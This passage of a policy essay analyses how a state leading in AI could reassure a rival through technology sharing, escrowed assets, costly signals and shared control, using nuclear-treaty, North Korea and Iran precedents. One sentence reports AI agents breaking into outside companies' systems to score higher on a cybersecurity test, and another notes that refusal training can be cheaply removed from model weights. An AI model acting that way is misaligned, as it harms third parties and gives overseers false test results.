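Researchers disagree about when a nuclear deal is easiest to make. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, says the best time is when a state first becomes able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Its threat is then believable, but further progress makes its promise of restraint less so. Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), expect deals early or late in a programme but not in between, and found support for this in the historical record. A state may refuse an early deal because it expects a more generous one when it is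 close to success. Both studies look at how far a state is from a weapon, while Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks result concerns how far it is behind another state, so neither confirms or refutes that result. But an AI rival might likewise keep racing for a while in the hope of a better offer.

### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without the bomb. Many of those states objected that they would get nothing in return. Several were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June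 1968.

The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, because the United States did not commit to helping every state that renounced nuclear weapons and also helped some that did not join. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to winning over the other countries. Both could be right, since governments may sell a treaty with promises they do not intend to keep in full. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, but alliances and security guarantees also explain part of that restraint.

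Civilian nuclear help may also spread the ability to build bombs. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation*, which uses data on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, finds that countries that receive such help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they face security threats. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is overstated. Miller accepts that energy programmes increase a state's technical capacity, so he and Fuhrmann disagree mainly about whether states use that capacity to build weapons. For AI, the added capacity would matter even if most recipients kept their word, because the leader would be supplying its main competitor.

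The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited weapons in countries that were mostly much weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union. It did not settle the race between those two powers, which kept their own arsenals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) quotes Boudreaux's argument that even such a treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China would have to make a much harder bargain over AI, in which one of them accepts the position that the treaty gave to countries without the bomb.

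### What would change with AI

The leader would first need something to offer. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research completed before a certain date, or disclosing particular milestones on a schedule. But Chinese companies already learn a good deal by imitating American models, without giving up their own research. The offer would be worth more if it included things outsiders cannot easily copy, such as training methods, but the leader would least like to share those. Letting the rival use a model through an online service would protect those methods, but it would not keep the rival close in capability, because the leader could cut off access at any time.

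Safety research may be easier to trade. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state that works out how to control advanced AI should share its solution, since others would probably adopt it. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such information reduces the danger to both sides, but a leader that would want its rival to have it anyway cannot credibly threaten to withhold it, and so can obtain little restraint in exchange.

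A rival also needs more than knowledge to resume a race. In the model, a side that has done no research for 25 periods resumes making discoveries as quickly as before. A real country would have lost researchers and experience, and it would still need enough chips. Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement could let the rival do related research, as the nuclear treaty allows countries to run civilian reactors. That would preserve its skills but make hidden work on the forbidden systems harder to detect.

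Shared technology could also speed up the race. The formal model assumes that a side's chance of making a discovery doesn't depend on how much it already knows. But if AI does a growing share of AI research, an older AI system from the leader could make the rival's secret research much more productive. The leader's newer systems could let it pull away, until even a lead of two discoveries is too large to close. The same transfers might then give away too much in one year and provide no reassurance in another.

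If the deal collapsed, the leader would face a more capable rival. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lagging state does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. A deal that kept a bitter rival close to the leader in capability would meet neither condition.

The hardest assumption to accept is that each side's payoff is fixed forever once the rival has let the leader reach transformative AI first. In the model, the loser suffers a loss of κ but keeps the benefits of everything it has received. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might take those benefits away, or impose a much larger loss than it had led the rival to expect. Technology sharing prevents the balance of power from shifting before the breakthrough, but it does not make the leader's promises about its later conduct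 more credible.

The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which Stafford and Trager list as topics for further work. In their example, the deal leaves the rival 2.4 worse off than if both sides stopped all research immediately, but the rival accepts because racing would leave it 4.7 worse off. It would prefer to attack if that permanently stopped both programmes and set it back by less than 2.4, little more than two periods' research spending. A real attack is less attractive because it would probably only delay the leader and might start a war. Still, a rival that fears what the leader will do after the breakthrough has a reason to attack even if every technology transfer arrives on time.

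## Payments in advance and assets held in escrow

A payment in advance lets the balance of power shift, whereas technology sharing holds it steady. The payment compensates the declining side while the rising side still needs its consent.

In the running example, the rising side's best credible offer already includes all of today's pie, but it is worth only 3.52 to the declining side, which would get 4.00 from fighting now. The rising side has to make up the missing 0.48 with something it already owns and will be unable to take back. It would still do better than in a war, with 0.9 × 7.20 − 0.48 = 6.00 instead of 4.00. A government without suitable assets could borrow against its expected gains.

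A declining government that received the money at once could still attack a few months later, while it was strong enough. This can't happen in the model, because a side that accepts an offer also gives up its chance to fight in that period. In practice, a third party can prevent it by holding the money until the shift is over. The declining side then receives the money one period later, so the account has to hold 0.48/0.9, or about 0.53.

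Hostile governments have used escrow before. In January 1981 Iran released 52 American hostages once nearly $8 billion of its frozen assets was in an escrow account at the Bank of England, held in the name of Algeria's central bank. But that was a single exchange, and a deal over AI would have to last for years.

### Paying the rival or penalising the leader

A payment escrow holds something for the rival and releases it as the rival complies. A forfeit escrow holds the leader's own property, which the leader loses if it abuses its power.

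In the running example, both kinds of escrow need the same amount. The declining side will accept peace if it can count on 3.33 after the shift, because 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4.00. That leaves the rising side with 6.67, which is 0.53 less than it could then get by fighting, so a forfeit of slightly more than 0.53 removes its temptation to fight. A larger forfeit can support a more generous promise, and 2.20 would be enough to protect an equal split of every pie. However, the deposit has to stay in place for as long as the promise needs protection, whereas a payment escrow is no longer needed once it pays out.

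Patell and Guest propose the forfeit kind and derive the same rule, that a deposit deters abuse only if it is at least as large as the gain from abuse. Its size therefore depends on the leader's gain, not the rival's loss. A conquered rival might lose nearly everything while an already rich leader gained little. A promise not to conquer may therefore need a smaller deposit than a promise to share wealth.

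### What could go into the account

| Asset | Who could seize or cancel it | Does it keep its value as AI advances? | Does it strengthen the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The government whose banks hold it | Poorly, if economies grow many times over | Only through what it buys |
| Shares in AI companies | The government whose laws the companies obey | Well, if those companies stay ahead | Little, unless they carry votes or access to secrets |
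| Computing capacity abroad | The host country, or anyone who can attack it | Poorly, unless the leader keeps adding new chips | A great deal if the rival captures it |
| Access to models online | The leader, at any moment | Only if it includes new models | Yes, while it lasts |
| Copies of model weights | Nobody, once the rival has them | Poorly, as newer models appear | Yes, permanently |

Money is the easiest asset to divide and release, but it has to be held somewhere, and the government there may be able to freeze it. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so dollars in an American bank would not reassure Beijing.

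Shares would hold their value better, because their price would rise if AI made the companies richer. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) discusses an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. But a share is a legal claim, and a leader that no longer feared its rival could cancel it, or move the valuable work to a government project in which the public body held no shares.

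Patell and Guest consider computing capacity a promising candidate for a forfeit. The leader would house many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. If the leader broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The leader would never need to bring the chips home, which makes a permanent deposit easier to accept.

The chips would lose value quickly, though. If the leader's total capacity doubles every nine months, chips that make up 20 per cent of it today will make up 5 per cent after eighteen months. The leader would also be running its models on machines that a foreign government could access. The leader could reduce the risk of theft by using the chips only for less sensitive work, but then losing them would matter less to it.

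The leader could offer the rival access to models through an online service that the leader could switch off. This would be a change of policy, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China in January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. Alternatively, a third party could hold a copy of a model's weights and run the service itself. If the third party released the weights to the rival, nobody could recall them after a violation.

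A payment that makes the rival militarily stronger can defeat its own purpose. In the running example, raising the declining side's present chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.56 would add 0.48 to its fighting value, as much as the payment was supposed to contribute. If the same increase came only after the shift, it would raise the best credible offer from 3.52 to 3.95 and almost close the gap without any payment. Defences that take years to build are therefore safer to offer than weapons the rival could use immediately.

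### Return dates, size and theft

If the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack afterward. Patell and Guest suggest either keeping the chips abroad indefinitely or returning them well after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI. The rival could use that delay to negotiate a new international order or to catch up.

How long the deposit must stay in escrow depends on what the declining side can expect after it is gone. Suppose that in the running example a forfeit escrow protects an equal split of every pie after the shift. When the escrow ends, the declining side can still count on 2.80, because the rising side would have to fight a destructive war to take more. Three protected periods of equal division raise the total offer to 4.06, which is enough for peace. A deposit of about 0.60 that holds its value can protect those three periods.

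The escrow requirement is much larger if the rising side becomes certain to win a war that would destroy only a twentieth of the pie. The declining side could then count on only 0.50 of a pie after the escrow ended. The equal split would have to last ten periods, and the deposit would have to start at about 2.93 pies.

Economic growth makes it even harder to deposit enough. Suppose that a leader puts 5 per cent of today's annual output into escrow, which for the United States would be roughly $1.5 trillion. AI then makes its economy ten times larger, and abusing its power would gain it half of one year's output at the new level, or five times today's annual output. The deposit would cover only 1 per cent of that gain. If the leader had instead deposited shares that grew in line with the economy, they would cover 10 per cent.

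Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI will not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or adding to the deposit as the economy grows. Artefacts would deter only a government that cared a great deal about them. Adding to the deposit later is itself a promise, and the leader has less reason to keep it by the time the additions are due.

A leader able to dominate its rival could also take its deposit back by force. To guard against this, the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an abuse, so the leader would have to attack the rival and the holder at the same time. If the holder had only an even chance of destroying the assets, the deposit would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. A holder prepared to destroy so much at short notice might also do it by mistake, which gives even an honest leader a reason to refuse to make the deposit.

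### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Most benefit-sharing proposals are about poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. The motives they discuss are economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the states that lead in AI. They discuss rivals briefly, as part of the geopolitical motive. They suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might offer competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect such programmes to be harder politically and riskier for security.

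*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) is also written mainly for countries outside the leading group. It combines redistributing economic gains with technology transfer and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Such proposals could help a leader recruit members for the kind of coalition Amodei once described. They do little to solve the commitment problem with China, because a payment to a third country does not raise what China can expect from peace.

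Benefit-sharing arrangements also depend on promises that governments often break. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 donors exceeded that target. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country may be worse off if it plans around shared benefits and the provider then withdraws them, and that a provider could threaten withdrawal to extract concessions.

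Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, explains why competing companies might want to sign one. In their model, the fastest company wins the race, but being safer slows a company down. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is for a company to lose the race, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. If the companies know each other's capabilities and the most capable one is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

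The clause makes losing less painful. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and companies consider the donation *w* times as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to

*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the best company is ahead by 0.2. It then chooses a safety level of 0.40. If it has to donate half the prize and *w* is 0.2, it chooses 0.72. Its own expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because a disaster is less likely, and the loser's payoff (with two companies) rises from 0.20 to 0.47. Companies gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous.

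Bova and colleagues also find that companies still racing rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. But a company that has won and avoided disaster gets 0.90 if it pays and 1.00 if it does not. Bova and colleagues concede that the winner might have gained enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. Losing a deposit worth a tenth of the prize would remove the temptation not to pay, but the company would have to make that deposit before the prize existed.

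Even a company subject to ordinary courts can rewrite its commitments. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that the company planned to abandon this arrangement, and it did when it restructured later in 2025.

### The 1994 agreement with North Korea

The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea (IAEA, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994) divided the exchange, including the payment, into steps, but it had no escrow. North Korea was the weaker country but the rising side, because it was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. The payer was therefore the declining side, unlike in the running example.

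| Stage | What the American side owed | What North Korea owed |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | The first deliveries of fuel oil | A freeze on its reactors within a month, with inspectors watching |
| During construction | Oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year | Continuation of the freeze |
| Before key nuclear parts arrived | A significant portion of two new power reactors | Full inspections, including checks on its past nuclear production |
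| Completion, planned for 2003 | Two working reactors | Completed dismantling of its old reactors |

The small early steps limited what either side could lose if the other cheated. The freeze on plutonium production lasted eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, said North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Hubbard had helped negotiate the deal, and nobody can test his estimate.

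An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was responsible for the oil and the reactors, but it had to keep raising money for them. By 1998 it was $47 million in debt and behind on its oil deliveries, as a senator complained in U.S. *Senate Hearing 105-652*. North Korea responded by starting maintenance work at its closed plutonium plant.

The shortfall in oil was small. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), North Korea had received 1.9 million tons of oil by the end of July 1999, at a cost of about $222 million. The schedule described by NTI, a nonproliferation organisation, implies about 2 million tons by then. At the same average price, all the oil due until late 2003 would have cost roughly half a billion dollars. If the United States and its partners had deposited that sum in 1994, they could have avoided repeatedly searching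 for funds.

The reactors were a bigger disappointment. KEDO did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002 and was unlikely to have the reactor working before 2008. If North Korea discounted the future by a tenth a year, a five-year delay alone cut the reactor's value to Pyongyang by 41 per cent. Inspections, which would take three or four years, were another source of delay. Washington wanted them to begin early, but the agreement allowed North Korea to wait until much of the construction was complete.

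In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a uranium-enrichment programme, a second route to the bomb. KEDO stopped its oil shipments in November. In December, North Korea expelled the inspectors after announcing that it would restart its frozen facilities. In January, it declared that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea's cheating only partly explains the agreement's collapse. Some Bush administration officials had wanted to end the agreement before they learned about the uranium. John Bolton, who oversaw arms control at the State Department, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". His reaction is an example of the type shift problem, since the government that had made the promises was no longer in office. A large deposit might have made leaving more expensive for the new government, but it would not have settled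 whether North Korea had violated the deal.

KEDO was poorly placed to settle that question because the governments judging whether North Korea had earned the reactors also owed them. Washington repeatedly pressed the board to cancel the reactors and Seoul resisted, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*. The board suspended construction in December 2003 and cancelled the project in May 2006. KEDO blamed North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to do what the supply contract required.

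38 North's *KEDO* (2021) argues that a nearly finished reactor would have been much better leverage than further promises, because Kim Jong Il could have seen it from the railway and weighed real electricity against his weapons. North Korea first tested a nuclear device a little over four months after the project ended.

Either side could leave the deal without losing much, because most of the payment was still to come and North Korea had kept its old reactors and their spent fuel. Keeping them also gave North Korea a way to respond when the oil was late. A rival that had fallen far behind in AI might have no comparable response, so a leader whose advantage was growing would have to put the whole payment where it could not take it back before the gap opened.

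## Restraint by the leader as reassurance

A leader that cannot put enough assets out of its own reach might instead try to convince its rival that it would not use superior AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise is weak evidence, because a leader that planned to dominate would make the same one. The leader needs a costly signal, which is an action that a leader planning to dominate would be less likely to take.

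### Gestures that only a trustworthy state would make

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out in 2000 when such gestures succeed. In his theory, a state is trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperative opponent. A gesture reassures if only a trustworthy state would make it. Such gestures are possible when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

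Suppose a state is either defensive or planning an invasion, and either kind gains 5 from being trusted. A defensive state loses only 2 by withdrawing tanks from the border, because it never meant to attack with them, but a state planning an invasion loses 8. Only the defensive state withdraws its tanks, so its opponent can relax. If both kinds of state could win trust by scrapping old equipment and giving up only 2, both would do so, and the opponent would learn nothing.

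Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who told the United Nations in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 people within two years, without asking the West for anything in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units, all of which would have been needed to invade Western Europe.

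The cuts also saved money that the struggling Soviet economy needed, so a government that only wanted a breathing space might have made them too. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming American national security adviser, suspected something similar in early 1989. Even cuts this large left many doubts in Washington, which lasted until Moscow let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall later that year.

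Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. Governments have a harder task than laboratory subjects, because nobody tells them how much each kind of opponent would lose by making a given gesture. AI makes the task harder still, because the leader has to reassure its rival about power the leader does not have yet, whereas Gorbachev gave up forces he already had.

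### Why an aggressive leader would pay too

Patell and Guest adapted this kind of signalling model to a leader that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The game has three steps:

1. The leader chooses a signal of size *m*.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
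3. If the rival has waited, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival V_B, which is more than *c*. If the leader holds back, both sides get 0, apart from any cost of the signal.

Let *c* be 10, V_D 50 and V_B 100. Suppose first that the signal is a sunk cost, which the leader bears whatever happens later. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because a successful signal prevents the attack and lets it collect 50 afterwards. No cost would therefore lead only the restrained leader to signal. Both would send a signal that costs 5, but only the aggressive leader would send one that costs 20, so sending it would be evidence of bad intentions.

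This reverses Kydd's condition, because the leader with the worst intentions now has the most to gain from being trusted. Gorbachev's sunk costs reassured others more effectively because his military cuts removed some of the means of attack. An AI leader that spent a fortune on a gesture but kept its best models could still dominate later.

Suppose the leader ties its hands by arranging to incur a penalty *m* only if it exploits its advantage. With a penalty of 20, an aggressive leader still gains 30 from exploitation. The rival foresees this, so it waits only if it thinks the chance of facing an aggressive leader is at most 10 per cent. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader would be 10 worse off if it exploited its advantage, so it holds back and the rival has no reason to attack. In general, tying hands works for both kinds of leader only if the penalty is at least as large as the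 gain from domination (V_D ≤ *m*).

Both kinds of leader would accept the penalty of 60, so the rival still does not know which kind it faces. The rival is safe anyway, because the penalty changes what an aggressive leader would do.

In one exceptional case, the signal also reveals the leader's type. An aggressive leader may fear that the rival will eventually catch up if the leader leaves its advantage unused. If it expects to lose 20 that way, it would rather fight now, at a loss of 10, than accept a penalty of more than 60 and have to hold back. Its refusal then reveals that it is aggressive, but this hardly reassures the rival, since war follows.

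| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | None on its later choice |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | None on its later choice |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Deters if the loss is large enough |
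| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets in escrow | Deters if the assets are valuable enough |

A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest suggest that a leader might value being admired for spreading prosperity more than ruling as a tyrant, especially if it could outgrow its rivals peacefully, but they doubt this would be enough by itself. The power shift problem recurs here, because if AI raises V_D from 50 to 150, a penalty of 60 that used to work no longer deters anyone.

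### Changes of government

The same game covers the type shift problem. Suppose a restrained leader has a chance *p* of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage, and nothing would then stop it from exploiting that advantage. The rival's expected loss from waiting is *p*V_B, so it attacks if *p* is greater than *c*/V_B, which is 10 per cent in the example.

If each presidential term has an independent 5 per cent chance of turning a restrained government aggressive, the cumulative risk is just under 10 per cent after two terms and about 14 per cent after three. Fast AI progress would leave fewer elections before the advantage arrives, but the rival also has to worry about every election while it lasts.

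Patell and Guest present the type shift as a threat to promises backed by penalties too, but that is true only if the penalty is too small to deter the new government. If the penalty exceeds what any successor could gain from domination, the rival does not need to care who wins the election. Type shifts are therefore a reason to rely on penalties instead of evidence of good character, although nobody can know in advance how much a future government would value domination.

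The American promise in the Iran nuclear deal did not survive a change of government. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Before negotiations ended, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

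The penalties in the deal were also one-sided. If a participant reported serious non-performance, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving.

Iran had signed the deal despite the senators' warning. It received much of the sanctions relief early and kept thousands of centrifuges, so it could expand enrichment again if Washington left, and it began doing so in 2019. A promise that might last only one presidency can still be worth accepting if the other side keeps a way to respond, but a rival facing a decisive advantage would not have one.

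### Measures the United States could take now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that would not need major technical breakthroughs. They think each would probably be inadequate alone but that together they might be enough.

Diplomacy is the least demanding form of reassurance. Regular talks would give a rival some evidence about American priorities and show Washington whether its assurances were working. They would also help a little with type shifts by giving the rival a chance to notice a change in American aims. But most diplomatic assurances require no sacrifice, and a rival may not reveal that it disbelieves them until it is preparing to attack.

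The United States could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter. The government could restrict access to versions of a system that lack this rule, audit any removal of the rule, and make changes to the specification in public.

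The rival would still have to believe that the military used the same version as everyone else. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Developers also cannot guarantee that a model will follow its specification. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A sovereignty rule is a reasonable statement of policy, but for now a rival could not treat it as a guarantee.

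Presidents could appoint officials with a record of using force carefully. But foreign governments may know little about those records, and the officials can leave or change their minds. The Defense Department could also stop withholding details of its most secret AI weapons programmes from most of Congress. That could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

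The most useful measure is probably tighter legal control over the decision to use force, because a president cannot repeal a law alone. Current rules leave presidents a lot of room. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without prior approval from Congress, and the Trump administration argued that it did not need approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran. For covert action, a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances and can sometimes delay it.

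New laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over "significant armed conflict", defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Congress did not pass that bill or similar ones in 2021 and 2023, and a future Congress might itself support domination.

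The combined effect of these measures depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. If each of five measures had an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping an aggressive government, at least one would work 83 per cent of the time. If one determined president could override them all, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. Most of the measures depend on the executive branch, so the true figure is probably closer to 30 per cent. Even that chance would be worth having if the rival were nearly indifferent between attacking and waiting.

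### When partial reassurance is enough

A rival may be in that position if it is unsure whether the leader will ever gain a decisive advantage. In the example, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the leader will get one. It then waits if it puts the chance that the leader would exploit the advantage at 40 per cent or less. A rival that was certain the leader would gain the advantage would wait only if it put that chance at 10 per cent or less.

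This is the best argument for restraint, and Patell and Guest rightly rest much of their case on it. But the reassurance weakens as the leader advances. If the rival later raises both of its 50 per cent estimates to 90 per cent, it will wait only if it puts the chance of exploitation at about 12 per cent or less. Measures that suffice today could become insufficient when the danger is greatest. They would still give the two sides time to negotiate something stronger.

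### Does restraint give away leverage?

In a policy paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in order to shape the rules for AI, and that their main task now is to avoid squandering their advantage. Someone who holds this view could reasonably worry about restraint, because if the leader promises never to threaten its rival's survival, the rival has one less reason to accept the leader's rules.

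However, a threat must come with a promise, because a rival that expects domination whether or not it accepts the rules has no reason to accept them. The leader can keep its leverage by making restraint conditional on compliance and by continuing to bargain over trade, technology and shared benefits. Patell and Guest point out that the purpose is to make a war against the United States less likely, which is an American interest. They admit that if a rival sees that fear of preventive war produces concessions, it may demand others unrelated to its survival.

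NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, raised a different objection in July, arguing that Beijing wants arms control for AI so that it can cheat while the rule of law makes the United States comply. This is a serious concern if the leader would be limiting itself in return for similar limits in China. If the leader is promising not to attack, the argument partly supports restraint, because the rival needs to believe that the United States will comply. The Iran deal shows that law gives this reassurance only when the promise is written into law.

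Others object that no promise could hold. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest largely concede this for a rival that is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. The near-term package would not be enough to reassure such a rival, so they turn to more speculative ideas, such as escrow and weapons that physically cannot strike first. I think the objection is right about this hardest case, but it isn't a reason to do nothing, because a rival is unlikely to be that certain for several years.

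### Other meanings of restraint

Mazarr proposes a different promise, in which the United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI projects. It would cover the period before anyone gains an advantage, whereas Patell and Guest focus mainly on what happens afterwards. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for such promises to solve the problem alone. He would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience to attacks and accidents.

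His optimism depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and unevenly across fields. If he is right, a rival could watch how the leader used each new capability before the next one arrived. Good behaviour would be better evidence, because the leader would have passed up real opportunities to do harm. If AI capabilities jumped suddenly, the rival would have no such record to judge.

Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy is not meant to win the race or limit its pace, but it could still help reassure the rival if the leader tolerated similar preparations there. A well-protected rival is harder to dominate, which lowers V_D and so reduces the penalty needed to make restraint believable. However, the leader would give up some of its ability to stop a dangerous project in the rival's territory.

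In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" to mean a general foreign policy of fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, and that a gap in AI matters only if large enough to undermine American security. A smaller military presence abroad might reassure China, though the policy isn't designed to signal anything to it. They also note that overseas raids and threats to seize land marked the first year of Trump's second term. A rival judging American character would give that conduct more weight than a statement about AI.

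### How foreign observers have read recent pauses

Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told interviewers the company had paused its model training after the July 2026 break-in. Little public evidence suggests that Beijing found this reassuring, and it had no particular reason to, because a company that has just suffered a security failure has good reason to pause for a while, whatever its government plans to do with AI later.

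That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The statement did not commit anyone to slowing down. In the headline of *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), Euronews also asked whether China might instead "pull ahead".

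Amodei's September call for a slowdown drew a much clearer response. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Chinese critics pointed out that he wanted China to cooperate eventually while asking Washington to deny it chips and widen the American lead. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) presented the proposals as an attempt to hold back competitors.

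In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted the others to. That same week, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China. Washington's message was therefore the opposite of reassuring, even if Amodei was sincere.

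Chinese state media have their own reasons to attack an American company, and their articles are poor evidence of what officials privately believe. But the criticism fits Kydd's test. A leader that wanted to preserve its dominance could make the same proposal as one that feared disaster, since both would like to slow a rival. Anthropic's earlier proposal for a pause had the same weakness. A commentary from Fudan University noted that it depended on laboratories in several countries stopping together under effective verification. Such an offer may be sensible, but the leader gives up nothing until others accept.

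Chinese experts were still unpersuaded in December. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy, rather than a slowdown in research.

A unilateral pause that visibly shrank the American lead would be a stronger signal, because a government set on dominance would be reluctant to give up any of its lead. But the rival would still not know what the leader would do once it was no longer worried about its technology. A government that feared losing control of its AI might pause for a year, solve the problem and then use the system against its rival.

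## Shared control and guarantees that are hard to revoke

A leader's restraint reassures a rival only as long as the leader keeps choosing it. The leader could instead give the rival or a third party some control over that choice. Governments have done this before, mostly within their own countries.

### Why a vote can be worth more than money

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave the vote to poorer people, who were likely to tax them, mainly because they feared revolution. The elite could have bought off the poor with money, but would have had no reason to keep paying once the danger passed. The vote let the poor set taxes themselves in later years.

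In their model, the threat of revolution is serious in some years and absent in others. Suppose that a poor person earns 50 a year, the average income is 100, and the highest workable tax rate is 40 per cent. If the state shares out the proceeds equally, the poor person ends up with 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70. A revolution would destroy part of the economy but give the poor person 60 a year for good. Let *q* be the chance that the threat is serious in any given year, and let the discount factor be 0.9. The best the elite can offer while keeping power is then worth as much as a steady income of

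70 − 18(1 − *q*).

The 18 is the 20 that the poor lose in a quiet year, discounted by a year. If the threat is serious one year in five, the offer is worth 55.6, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 70. Money is enough only if *q* is at least about 0.44, which makes the poor dangerous often enough to keep the payments coming. By the same logic, a rival that the leader is about to outgrow should hold out for a share of control, because it will soon be unable to threaten anyone.

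The result depends on the strong assumptions that nobody can take the vote back and that the new voters form a majority. A smaller share of the vote "has no commitment value", because the elite could still outvote the poor. A veto would have partial commitment value, because it would let a rival block a dangerous deployment but would not make the leader pay what it had promised.

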